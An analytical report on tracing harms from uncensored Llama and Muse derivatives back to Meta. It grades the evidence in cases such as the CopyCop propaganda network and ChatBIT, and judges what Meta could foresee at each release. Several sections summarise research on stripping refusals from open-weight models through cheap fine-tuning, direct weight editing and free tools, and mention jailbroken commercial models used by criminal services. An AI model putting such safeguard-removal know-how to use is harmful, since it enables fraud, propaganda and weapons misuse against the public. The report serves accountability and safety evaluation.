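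The policy also helps to establish which uses are legitimate. A hosting site can cite a rule the uploader accepted when it removes a derivative advertised for fraud, and investigators can show that a deployer was acting outside the terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, observes that such policies are common across digital services and unevenly enforced, so Meta is not unusual in rarely, if ever, enforcing its rules in public.

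Both sides have a point, because they have different users in mind. The licence probably does influence utilities, hospitals and software companies. The propaganda network has no reason to care about it, so a record-keeper deciding whether Meta had an effective safeguard against hostile derivatives should give the policy almost no weight. The good it does among companies should be recorded separately, as part of Meta's influence on ordinary commercial use.

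### Looser terms for the Muse models

Meta dropped most of these rules for Muse Glimmer. Its Apache 2.0 licence has no list of forbidden uses, and people who share a modified version need only include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. They do not have to put Meta's name on the derivative. Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology group OpenUK, called the terms "markedly different from Llama" and praised the absence of commercial restrictions (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

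The model card, in a copy published by the redistributor Unsloth as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes illegal use as out of scope and refers readers to a separate Meta "Usage Policy". But Apache 2.0 does not make permission to use the model depend on following such a policy. Unless Meta obtains a user's agreement in some other way, the record-keeper should treat the policy as advice, like the developer guide. Someone who removes Glimmer's refusals and uses it for propaganda may be breaking the law, but unlike with Llama 3, Meta could not point to a breach of the licence.

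Muse Spark Open has its own licence. The Indian newspaper Financial Express reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must notify Meta and sign a commercial agreement before selling access to the model or its derivatives as an online service. Smaller users can fine-tune it and build products on it without paying. The reported terms are commercial and would not affect a propaganda outfit running the model on its own machines. They could still help with safety, because Meta will have to negotiate with the large hosts and could ask them to refuse uncensored versions. A record-keeper should check the licence itself for a use policy before calling any misuse of a Muse Spark Open derivative forbidden.

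Meta's attitude to foreign use also seems to have softened. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang expects developers in China to use the model and considers foreign adoption a good thing. This does not contradict Meta's 2024 statement, because civilian developers are not the Chinese military. But it does mean that Meta expects the model to be distributed widely, including in places where it would struggle to enforce a contract.

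### Recording a rule that Meta did not enforce

In the Llama policy, the user promises to follow the rules. Meta asks people to report violations but does not undertake to investigate them, and it may terminate the licence but does not have to. If a fraudster uses Llama and Meta does nothing, only the fraudster has broken a promise.

Meta makes one commitment of its own in the policy's opening sentence, which says it is "committed to promoting safe and fair use" of its tools. This promise is weak because publishing the policy arguably fulfils it, and Meta names no action that it could be shown to have failed to take. Not responding to a reported violation would break a promise only if Meta had said somewhere, such as to a government or in a safety framework, that it would act on such reports.

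Failing to enforce a rule can still count against Meta, but only if Meta knew about a particular violation and could have done something useful about it. Suppose a well-known site hosts an uncensored Llama 3.2 derivative advertised for phishing. The site removes files when the developer asks, but Meta doesn't respond for a year after someone reports the model. That would count against Meta, even if other copies survived. Failing to sue Dougan in California would not, because a lawsuit would be unlikely to stop him.

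Treating every unenforced rule as a breach would also perversely reward Meta for forbidding nothing. Meta banned the use of Llama 3 for disinformation but put no such ban in Muse Glimmer's licence, so the same propaganda campaign would damage Meta's record if it used Llama 3 but not if it used Muse Glimmer.

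## Tracing a harm back to a Llama derivative

A propaganda campaign breaks the Llama 3 policy only if its operators used Llama 3, and outsiders can rarely tell which model they used. An article on a fake news site has no label identifying the model that generated it. Investigators have to work backwards from the article to its publishers, then to their software, and finally to a particular release of Llama, usually knowing less at each step.

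### Four grades of evidence

Suppose police are investigating the gang that cheated pensioners with a retrained copy of Alder's model. A gang member might confess and name the model, or the police might find its files on a seized laptop. Without a confession or the files, an analyst might notice that the letters resemble that model's output and that criminals were downloading it at the time. Or a newspaper might call the letters "Alder-generated" without investigating further.

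| Grade | Typical evidence | What a safety record can say |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted by the operator | Whoever ran the model names it | The operator used this model, in the operator's own terms, unless there is reason to doubt them |
| Shown by technical traces | Model files, server logs, code, internal documents, text that few other models would produce | Whatever the trace identifies, which may be only a family of models |
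| Inferred | Timing, resemblance, popularity, the operator's habits | Probable use, with the reasons and the degree of confidence. The case stays out of any total of established cases |
| Merely alleged | Somebody asserts it and gives no grounds | Nothing against the developer. The claim is a lead to follow up |

The order is only a guide, because operators sometimes lie. A criminal selling a hacking tool may exaggerate what it runs on, and a server log would then be better evidence than his word. An admission deserves the most weight when it is specific and against the speaker's interest.

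Most cases need more than one evidence grade. A gang member may confess to fraud in detail without knowing which model the gang's programmer installed, so the fraud is admitted but the model is at best inferred. A single grade for the whole case would make the guess about the software look as solid as the confession. For Meta's record, four claims need separate grades: that somebody did harm, that a Llama model was involved, that it came from a particular release and was altered by a particular party, and that the alteration made a difference.

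### Who runs the CopyCop sites

Recorded Future calls the Russian propaganda network CopyCop, and other researchers know it as Storm-1516. The firm's strongest evidence concerns the network's websites. Its analysts counted at least 200 new sites between January and September 2025. Of these, 35 posed as American news outlets, at least 141 posed as French ones, and smaller groups targeted Canada, Armenia and readers of Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. An earlier report covered another 94 aimed at Germany. These figures add up to 294, but Recorded Future gives the total as both "over 300" and "at least 300".

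The analysts linked the sites through technical traces. The operators registered domains in batches, including 35 on a single day in January, and reused servers and throwaway email accounts. One site shares a server in Russia with what are almost certainly John Mark Dougan's personal projects.

The Washington Post first reported the evidence for Russian military funding. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Belton, 2024) described more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the full article, which the Maine newspaper Sun Journal republished, the documents recorded payments to Dougan's Moscow bank account from an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, starting in April 2022. In the spring of 2024, Dougan's sites were having trouble getting access to Western AI systems,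 and he began lobbying for a server that could generate its own content, which started up that summer.

The U.S. Treasury Department later gave a matching account when it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute that worked with Dougan. It said the institute had built a server for generative AI tools with direction and money from the GRU. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the GRU also paid for the server's maintenance and the rent on the apartment that housed it, and that the institute ran its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it.

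Dougan denies nearly all of this. He told the Post that he did not run sites such as DC Weekly, that he had no connection to Russian intelligence, and that the documents must be fabrications. The record should include his denial, but shared servers, leaked documents and a government's findings together outweigh it, so a record-keeper can treat the operation and its funding as shown by traces.

None of that evidence identifies a model. Recorded Future says its findings corroborate the Post's, and that the Post found the network likely ran an uncensored version of Llama 3. But the Sun Journal article describes an "AI generator" and a new server without mentioning Llama, so the identification of Llama depends on Recorded Future's own findings.

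### Four clues about the model

The first clue comes from Dougan, who complained at a Moscow round table in January 2025 that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. This is close to an admission, and it is the only clue in which anyone involved names Meta's model. But Dougan was talking about models he hoped to train, and he denies running the sites. In the remarks Recorded Future quotes, he never says that a Llama model wrote the sites' articles.

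The second clue comes from an interview Dougan gave to French media in June 2025. He said he ran his own models and did not rely on commercial services, and the footage shows a computer script with a function called restart_ollama(). Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own machine. Recorded Future also found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with such models, on a web domain linked to him. This is good evidence of self-hosting, but it does little to show that he used Llama, since Ollama also runs models from Alibaba, Google, Mistral and others.

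The third clue was a passage of model output left by mistake in an article published on 19 February 2025 on a site called Bayou City News. The passage stated that the model could not visit websites and would work from its knowledge up to January 2023. Recorded Future compared this date with the March 2023 knowledge cutoff (the date of the latest material in the training data) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and judged the two dates close enough.

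They may be, but a cutoff date is weak evidence of which model someone used. Models often output the wrong cutoff date for themselves, as Recorded Future acknowledges, and many models from different companies have cutoffs in 2023. A model fine-tuned on another model's answers can also pick up that model's statements about itself, including the date. The evidence also comes from a single article, and the operators could have changed models several times in the months before or after it.

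The last clue is popularity. Recorded Future looked for the most downloaded uncensored Llama models on Hugging Face and in Ollama's library, and found two candidates, Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi. Ollama's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3* page shows 942,600 downloads. If Dougan picked an uncensored Llama from a list, he quite possibly picked this one. But this inference calls for caution, because the same reasoning would lead to Dolphin in almost any case of anonymous Llama 3 misuse. Dougan also wanted to fine-tune his own model, so he may not have used somebody else's.

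Recorded Future expresses different levels of confidence in different parts of its report. It claims "new evidence that CopyCop uses" uncensored models based on Llama 3 in the summary, describes two models as "likely being used" in the key findings, and describes one of them as "potentially being used" in the detailed discussion. The last wording fits the evidence best. The case appears in the OECD's incident log without these qualifications.

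### Llama 3 or Llama 3.1

The summary and the detailed discussion also differ on the release. Recorded Future names Llama 3 in the summary, but in discussing the cutoff clue, it says the closest match is an uncensored model based on "Llama-3.1-8b", gives that model a cutoff of March 2023, and names Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi as the two most popular uncensored versions of it.

Meta's model cards, the information sheets it publishes with each model, list a knowledge cutoff of March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and December 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024) lists December 2023 for every size of Llama 3.1. If a model's output gives its cutoff as January 2023, that date is two months too early for the smaller Llama 3 and eleven months too early for any Llama 3.1.

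Both candidates are also Llama 3 models, according to their makers. Lexi's maker, Orenguteng on Hugging Face, published separate versions for Llama 3.1, so Recorded Future could have named one of those if it had meant the later release. The simplest explanation is that the analysts mistakenly wrote "3.1" instead of "3" and the summary is correct.

Anyone who copied the mistaken "3.1" from the detailed discussion into a commitment record would test Meta on default safeguards that came only with that later release. Meta describes these safeguards in the Llama 3.1 card as part of its demonstration software.

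### Dolphin and Lexi

The two candidates differ in a way that affects the case against Meta. *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b* names the base model, Meta-Llama-3-8B, as its starting point in the card's header, the training settings and the suggested citation. Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes trained that model for two and a half days on eight processors, using conversations, coding exercises and mathematics problems. They had filtered this material "to remove alignment and bias" so that the model would comply with almost any request.

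Dolphin's makers therefore had no refusals to remove, and they trained an assistant without adding any. If Dolphin generated the propaganda, the case bears on Meta's decision to publish a base model, not on Llama 3's safety training.

*Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored* states that Lexi was made from the instruct model, which had Meta's refusal training. Orenguteng's changes overrode that training. If Lexi wrote the articles, the case does involve refusal removal, and it becomes relevant how cheaply refusals can be removed.

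Nobody outside the network can currently say which it was. Hartford and colleagues warn that a fault in their training data makes Dolphin talk too much about its "system message", the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. An investigator could look for signs of Dolphin by searching the archived sites for articles that mention a system message for no reason. None of the leaked passages that Recorded Future quotes does so. This is only slight evidence against Dolphin, because the model card also explains how to suppress the fault.

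Both makers warn that their models will comply even with unethical requests, advise anyone offering the model as a service to add protections first, and tell users that they are responsible for what they create. Both release their models under Meta's Llama 3 licence, but Dolphin's name breaks the licence's naming rule, so a search for misuse of Llama by model name could miss one of the most widely downloaded derivatives.

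Hartford and colleagues trained Dolphin partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. Anyone who counts whatever Dolphin writes against Meta because Meta supplied the base model has to explain why OpenAI's contribution doesn't count.

### What the CopyCop entry can say

CopyCop has deceived people, but the Llama model may have had little to do with its worst deceptions. According to Recorded Future, the sites carry targeted fakes, which the Moscow institute and sometimes Dougan himself prepare. They also carry a large volume of ordinary news that a language model has rewritten, which makes the sites look real. Of the 35 American sites, six had published original fakes or attracted mentions on social media, and the other 29 had so far only republished news.

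Many of the fakes that spread furthest were videos, audio or forged documents, which a text model does not produce. Others appeared too early to have come from a Llama 3 derivative. The network's first viral success, a false story that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1.1 million at Cartier, appeared in October 2023, six months before Llama 3 was released, when the network was still using other companies' AI.

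The audience figures have the same problem. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, told the Post that material from Dougan and his associates had received 64 million views by October 2024, up from 37.7 million in May. Sadeghi also said that output and the number of sites had jumped after the new server started. The server and the growth may well be connected, but the total includes views of the videos, and nobody has estimated how many views went to text that a Llama derivative wrote.

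It is also unclear whether removing refusals helped the network. The model's main job was to rewrite news articles, which an ordinary instruct model will usually do. Dougan complained that Western models had a Western bias, but a model without refusals can keep that bias. Removing the bias would take training on material such as the TASS articles, and there is no evidence that he ever received them. In the leaked passages, the model has trouble with formatting or asks for clearer instructions, but it never declines on principle. An uncensored model would be expected to behave this way, but so would a standard one that did not treat the request as objectionable.

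A fair entry for the case would record that technical traces show a Russian-funded network using self-hosted language models, and that Dougan's own remark makes a Llama model likely. It would list Llama 3 8B as the inferred release, and note that who modified the model and what effect removing its refusals had are unknown. This evidence justifies asking what Meta promised and foresaw for Llama 3, but it doesn't support the claim that the missing refusals made the campaign possible.

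### ChatBIT

In November 2024, Reuters reported on a Chinese military tool whose developers had themselves identified the Llama model behind it. In an academic paper published that June, Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described adapting the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 into a tool called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions, process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

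An admission in a signed paper is about as good as evidence of this kind gets. It identifies the model, who modified it and for what purpose, but it does not document any harm. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and 100,000 training examples is a small number for a tool meant to advise commanders, so it may have been only an experiment.

Removing the model's refusals does not seem to have played a part. The researchers wanted a model that knew more about military matters, and a standard model would try to answer most questions about them. A model that still refused to help build a bomb could have served them nearly as well. Meta's refusal training was never meant to prevent this kind of use. The only barrier was the policy's ban on military applications, which Meta cited when it called the use unauthorised.

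A safety record should therefore list ChatBIT as an established prohibited use with no documented harm. Critics sometimes present it as the gravest misuse of Llama because of who was behind it. The concern about arming a rival military is reasonable, but it is about what such tools might do later, and a safety record should keep that separate from harm already done.

### The surveillance tool in OpenAI's threat report

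In February 2025 OpenAI published a report on accounts it had banned for misusing ChatGPT. One group had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool meant to monitor social media in Western countries for posts about protests and report them to the Chinese authorities. The tool itself appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models.

OpenAI could say this because it had seen what the operators typed, including code. This technical evidence was partial, because OpenAI saw only the pieces the operators wanted help with and could not inspect the working tool or confirm that any agency had bought it. A record should therefore keep the word "appeared". The claims in the sales material deserve less trust than the code, since people who sell surveillance software have an incentive to exaggerate who uses it.

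Nothing OpenAI published suggests that anyone had removed the model's refusals. Picking out posts about protests is a routine task for a language model, and the model cannot detect that the summary will go to a security service. Perhaps nobody altered the weights at all, in which case the tool would be a use of Llama and, strictly speaking, would not belong in a list of derivatives.

OpenAI competes with Meta, but that is no reason to dismiss its finding, because OpenAI had the access needed to make it and the finding also embarrassed OpenAI. ChatGPT helped build the tool and Llama appears to have run it, so a comparison of the two companies that lists the case under Meta should also list it under OpenAI.

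### Sexual role-play services

In June 2023 The Washington Post described a chatbot called Allie, which an anonymous developer had built on Meta's first LLaMA model for sexual role-play, including violent fantasies. The developer himself told the newspaper that he had used LLaMA. The character was presented as an 18-year-old, so on the published facts the case does not belong among those involving minors, although it is sometimes listed there.

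Meta released the first LLaMA only as a base model, so Allie's case does not involve refusal removal. Whoever turned the model into a chatbot decided what it would refuse. The developer also got the model before Meta's first open release, so the case is better evidence about the 2023 leak than about later models.

The evidence on minors comes from a March 2025 report by the research company Graphika, which counted more than 10,000 chatbots that users of role-play sites had labelled or designed as sexualised minors. The finding is serious, but it is mainly about the sites and their users. Some of the bots ran on jailbroken commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a character's public description doesn't normally show which model it runs on. A record-keeper therefore cannot count Graphika's total against Meta. Each bot needs its own evidence that it ran on Llama, and for most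 of them this is only alleged.

Missing refusals would matter more for this harm than for any other that people attribute to derivatives. A standard instruct model is trained to firmly decline such requests, so a service that depends on accepting them needs a model that complies. If a site operator were shown to run an altered Llama instruct model, the link between refusal removal and harm would be much stronger than it is for CopyCop.

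### Criminal services

In *Malla* (2024), Lin and colleagues at Indiana University identified 212 services that sell access to language models for crime, such as writing malware and phishing emails. Some sellers got round safety measures by running uncensored open-weight models. Others passed requests to commercial models, such as OpenAI's, with prompts written to defeat their refusals.

Transformer summarised the study by saying that "jailbroken versions of Llama 2" powered many of these tools. The summary leaves out the commercial half, and "jailbroken" is ambiguous. Jailbreaking usually means tricking a model with a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, whereas an uncensored derivative has different weights. Meta could reduce jailbreaking by training its next model to resist such prompts, but someone could still remove that training by changing the weights. A record-keeper should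 find out which meaning a source intends before calling a case a misused derivative.

The uncensored models were sold on their lack of refusals, and it is reasonable to infer that this mattered. But the study documents a market. The researchers showed that a service would write malicious code when asked, which doesn't establish that a customer used that code against anyone. They say only that Llama 2 had likely "been exploited" for this purpose.

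Transformer also mentions two cases of actual attacks. The security company CrowdStrike suspected that somebody had used Llama 2 in a 2023 breach of a North American financial services firm. Transformer gives no grounds for the suspicion, so the Llama link is an allegation until CrowdStrike's reasons are public. In the other case, a ransomware hacker said that he had used Llama to sort through stolen data. This is an admission by the person who used the model, though a criminal's claim about his tools is hard to check. An unaltered model will also sort documents for any office, so the model's refusals probably had nothing to do with the harm the victims suffered.

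### The cases side by side

| Case | Llama model | Who altered it | Documented harm | Evidence for Llama | Did removing refusals matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Probably Llama 3 8B | Unknown | Readers deceived, with Llama's share unknown | Family close to admitted, release inferred | Unknown, and impossible if the model was Dolphin |
| ChatBIT | Llama 2 13B | Chinese researchers, some at military institutes | None | Admitted | No sign of it |
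| Surveillance tool | A Llama model | Unknown, possibly nobody | None shown to any individual | Inferred from partial traces | Unlikely |
| Allie | First LLaMA | Anonymous developer | Violent sexual content, no identified victim | Admitted | No, since Meta had trained in none |
| Role-play bots counted by Graphika | Unknown for most | Unknown | Sexualised depictions of minors | Alleged for most individual bots | It would, wherever an instruct model was used |
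| Services in *Malla* | Llama 2 in some | Unknown | Criminal tools on sale | Inferred | Probably, for the uncensored ones |
| Financial firm breach | Llama 2 | Unknown | A company hacked | Alleged | Unknown |
| Ransomware data | A Llama model | Unknown, possibly nobody | Data stolen from victims | Admitted, unverified | Probably not |

No row combines a well-documented harm, firm evidence that a particular Llama derivative was used, and good reason to think that removing refusals made the harm possible. Such a case may still exist. Scammers rarely disclose their methods, and someone running a model at home leaves few traces for outsiders to find. The list is bound to favour people who talk about what they did, such as academics and boastful criminals, and operations large enough to attract a security company's attention.

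Derivatives of Muse Glimmer may be even harder to trace, because they do not have to carry Meta's name. An investigator who finds one on a seized computer may have to compare its weights with Meta's to learn where it came from.

### Common errors in counting cases

Researchers and journalists often test uncensored models and report which requests the models comply with, as in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Such a test can show what a derivative will do and is useful evidence of what Meta could have foreseen. But only the tester received the output. Counting it as a harm would also penalise open-weight developers for being easy to study, because a developer's record would get worse the more carefully people studied its models.

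Another error is to accept the label "Llama-based" without checking its source. It may come from a seller's advertisement, a model's description of itself, or a reporter's guess that a cheap uncensored model was probably a Llama. A model's description of itself is unreliable because a model fine-tuned on another company's output may name that company as its maker. Even a correct label is weak evidence of how a model behaves. A user discussion on the page for a later Lexi model, which was marketed for its lack of restrictions, was titled "There are still refusal behaviors".

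Incident databases can easily record one case as several, as they did with Dougan's network. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, lists the network as incident 701, with 36 reports attached. It lists a fake video about Tim Walz, the Democrats' 2024 vice-presidential candidate, as incident 824, with another 16 reports. Times Now's *Who Is John Mark Dougan?* (2024) is filed under incident 701 and The Telegraph's *Former US marine ‘hired by Russians to spread lies that Tim Walz groped students’* (2024) under incident 824, but both articles retell the same Washington Post investigation. The OECD's log has a separate entry for the network, based on Recorded Future's later findings.

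It is reasonable for a database of harms to list the Walz video separately, because the video hurt a particular person. Someone assessing Llama needs a different unit of counting, since the video is not evidence about a text model and the 52 reports do not describe 52 separate discoveries. Website totals can also be inflated. Adding Recorded Future's figure for 2025 to the one in its earlier report on Germany would count the same 94 sites twice.

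A workable rule is to count one case for each operator using one model over one period, and to list the separate harms under it. Several articles based on the same documents count as one piece of evidence. CopyCop would then be a single case of probable Llama 3 misuse, however many sites it opens. If its operators were shown to have switched to another developer's model, that would be a new case in that developer's record.

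## Judging what Meta could foresee and prevent before each release

Once a record-keeper has tied a harm to a particular Llama model, Meta can fairly be judged only on what it could have foreseen and prevented when it released that model. The reasonable standard was lower for Llama 2 in July 2023 than for Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Between those releases, researchers measured how cheaply people could remove refusals, and OpenAI showed how a developer could test for the consequences before releasing a model. In May 2026 a newspaper removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. That is alarming, but Meta could not have known it in 2023.

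A company can foresee a harm without being able to prevent it. Meta could tell from the start that someone would use Llama for fraud, but whether it could have prevented that without withholding the weights depends on the kind of fraud and the methods available at the time.

### How cheap refusal removal became

People were sharing uncensored assistants before Llama 2 came out. In May 2023, Eric Hartford published a chat model based on the first LLaMA after removing refusals from its training conversations. Meta could see from his work that people wanted such models, but not how well Llama 2's safety training would hold up, because Meta had not trained the first LLaMA to refuse requests.

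Evidence that fine-tuning could weaken Llama 2's safeguards came in October 2023, three months after the model's release. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, reported that the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of test requests before fine-tuning, 50% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and about 80% after a hundred. Weakening the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same way cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened both models' refusals, though by less.

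At the end of that month, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish published *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They retrained Llama 2 models of three sizes with one processor and less than $200. The largest then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general abilities. In *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and the same three researchers reported a similar result for the 13-billion-parameter model, also for less than $200. The two papers should count as one team's finding, which Qi's team supports independently.

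Lermen and colleagues also argued that developers deciding whether to release model weights should evaluate the risks from fine-tuning as a core part of that decision. Meta released Llama 3 less than six months later.

By then, Anjali Gopal and colleagues had run a rough version of such an evaluation on Llama 2. They held a hackathon in which participants asked for help obtaining a dangerous virus, using both the standard 70-billion-parameter chat model and a version tuned to remove its refusals. The standard model usually declined, but the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information. The researchers had no comparison group using only a search engine, so they could not tell how much the model had added.

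By the time Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, people no longer had to retrain a model to remove its refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, published in June by Andy Arditi and colleagues, showed that directly editing the weights disabled refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities and required no harmful training examples. The researchers had put an early account online in April, nine days after Llama 3 came out. At the start of July, Dmitrii Volkov reported in *Badllama 3* that he had removed the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in thirty, on a single processor.

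These studies measure how willing a model becomes to comply with harmful requests. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much dangerous capability a model's refusals conceal. It compares safety-trained models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request. The gap between the two widened as the models grew. Refusal training therefore holds back more in a larger model, and removing it from an open release takes away more protection.

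### The Financial Times test and Meta's silence

The ten-minute figure comes from a test that the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published in May 2026, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The tool's creator said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

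The test added little to what researchers already knew about Llama. The law firm Akerman (2026) points out that the underlying research had been public since 2024, and that the tool automated the work for people without specialist knowledge. That automation still matters, because removing safety features might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor", as Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper. A developer releasing a model now has to assume that anyone who wants a version without refusals will get one, probably on the day of release.

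Meta declined to comment. Alice had not notified Meta or Google before giving The Irish Times its findings, so Meta had not ignored a private warning from Alice. The newspaper also quotes a person close to Meta as saying that the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and doesn't release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

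Akerman wrongly presents this remark as Meta's own statement. The remark also can't describe the tested model, Llama 3.3, because Meta released that model in December 2024, two months before publishing the first version of its framework and sixteen months before the version the person named. Google did reply on the record, calling this kind of refusal removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

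### What a developer could have tested or built in

OpenAI published the clearest example of a hostile fine-tuning test in August 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to fine-tune it as a capable attacker would, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it could also browse the web, and in hacking, where they trained it on security puzzles.

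The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

The method has obvious gaps. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it tested for two kinds of harm using the training techniques of 2025. An attacker can keep the weights for years and retrain them as techniques improve.

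A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material related to biological threats and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the main training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

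Filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small, and biology suits filtering because much of its dangerous material is specialised. Ethayarajh worried that a model trained without such material could be too "naive" to notice malicious use. Meta had made much the same objection in its guide for developers. The objection is weaker for an open-weight model, because someone modifying the model can remove whatever caution it learned from the material.

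Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a model's safeguards survive further training, is the least proven option. In August 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues described such a method, tested on a Llama 3 model, whose safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. That December Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that modest changes to the attack defeated safeguards that had looked durable. Critics cannot reasonably say that Meta should have relied on tamper resistance for Llama 3.3 or Llama 4, because the published evidence suggested that it did not yet work.

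Meta could have run a hostile fine-tuning test without inventing anything new. In 2023 it had the staff, processors and fine-tuning methods, and outsiders with $200 did a small part of the work. A fair objection is that no settled procedure existed, and OpenAI published one four months after Llama 4's release.

### What Meta tested before the Llama releases

For Llama 2, Meta described red teaming by more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. It also asked testers whether the model could help produce weapons, and reported that their findings were marginal and that it had mitigated them. Such testing finds weaknesses in the instruct model that Meta can then fix with more training, but the results do not apply to derivative models.

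Meta used a better test for Llama 3. According to the April 2024 model card, outside experts assessed whether the model made misuse involving chemical, biological and similar weapons easier than it already was with web search. Meta also tested whether the model wrote insecure code or helped with cyberattacks when asked.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the research paper Meta published with Llama 3.1, gives the most detailed account of the company's testing. Meta had 62 of its employees attempt hacking exercises, first with only the internet and then with the 405-billion-parameter model as well. Neither novices nor experts did significantly better with the model. In a separate study, pairs of participants spent six hours drafting fictitious plans for a chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 and extra tools. Experts judged the plans, and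 Meta reported no significant advantage for the pairs using the model.

These experiments measured what people could do, which OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did not, and they had the comparison group that Gopal's hackathon lacked. But Meta doesn't describe giving participants a version with its refusals removed. If participants used the standard model, every refusal they ran into would have made Llama 3 look less helpful than it would be to someone who had spent $200 to remove the refusals.

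Meta relied on the same work for the next releases. It judged that the Llama 3.1 weapons testing also covered the two smallest Llama 3.2 models because they were less capable. In the model card for Llama 3.3, it referred to testing of the Llama 3 family. Applying a result to a weaker model is sensible, provided the original result covered the right version.

In the Llama 4 model card, from April 2025, Meta reported expert-designed evaluations of chemical and biological risk and a set of hacking challenges. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. Meta also reported filtering the training data to reduce child safety risks, a safeguard that users cannot simply reverse by removing the models' refusals.

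In these accounts, Meta does not describe testing any Llama model that it had retrained to be harmful. It may have done so privately, in which case publishing the results would have been the easiest way to answer its critics after October 2023.

### Release by release

The table covers all of Meta's open releases but not the first LLaMA, which leaked. The last column lists only measures available at the time, and listing a measure doesn't mean it would have changed Meta's decision.

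| Release | What the public knew about refusal removal | What Meta reported testing | What else Meta could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | People were sharing uncensored assistants made from the first LLaMA. Nobody had published a price for stripping Llama 2 | Red teaming by more than 350 people | A hostile fine-tuning test of its own design, or holding back the base models |
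| Llama 3, April 2024 | Under $200 to strip the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 | Expert comparison with web search on weapons, and cyber tests | The fine-tuning evaluation that Lermen and colleagues had urged, or holding back the base models |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Direct editing of weights, and minutes on one processor for Llama 3 | Experiments with people on hacking and on planning attacks | The same experiments with refusals removed |
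| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | As for Llama 3.1 | For the two smallest models, reliance on the Llama 3.1 weapons testing | As for Llama 3.1. Tamper-resistant training was a new and unproven idea |
| Llama 3.3, December 2024 | As for Llama 3.1 | Reference to weapons testing of the Llama 3 family | As for Llama 3.1. Researchers had begun to show that tamper resistance failed |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | As for Llama 3.1 | Expert-designed weapons evaluations and hacking challenges, with data filtering for child safety | A hostile fine-tuning test. Filtering of biological data was possible, but the evidence for its durability came that August |
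| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Ten minutes with a free tool | Benchmarks in chemistry and biology, with other ratings inferred from a stronger model | A hostile fine-tuning test on OpenAI's published pattern, and filtering with published results behind it |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | As for Muse Glimmer | Meta says that it passed the company's release criteria | As for Muse Glimmer |

The case that Meta fell short with Llama 2 is weak. Meta could have tried removing the model's safety training itself, and a cautious company might have, but no outsider had yet shown how little this would cost. Meta's critics tend to cite the $200 figure against this release, but researchers could produce that figure only once they had the Llama 2 weights.

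The case for counting misuse against Meta is stronger from Llama 3 onwards. By then, Meta had notice that its safety training could be removed cheaply, and researchers had told developers what to test. Meta could be expected to know about this research before releasing a successor because it concerned the company's own flagship model, though publication does not prove that the right people at Meta read it.

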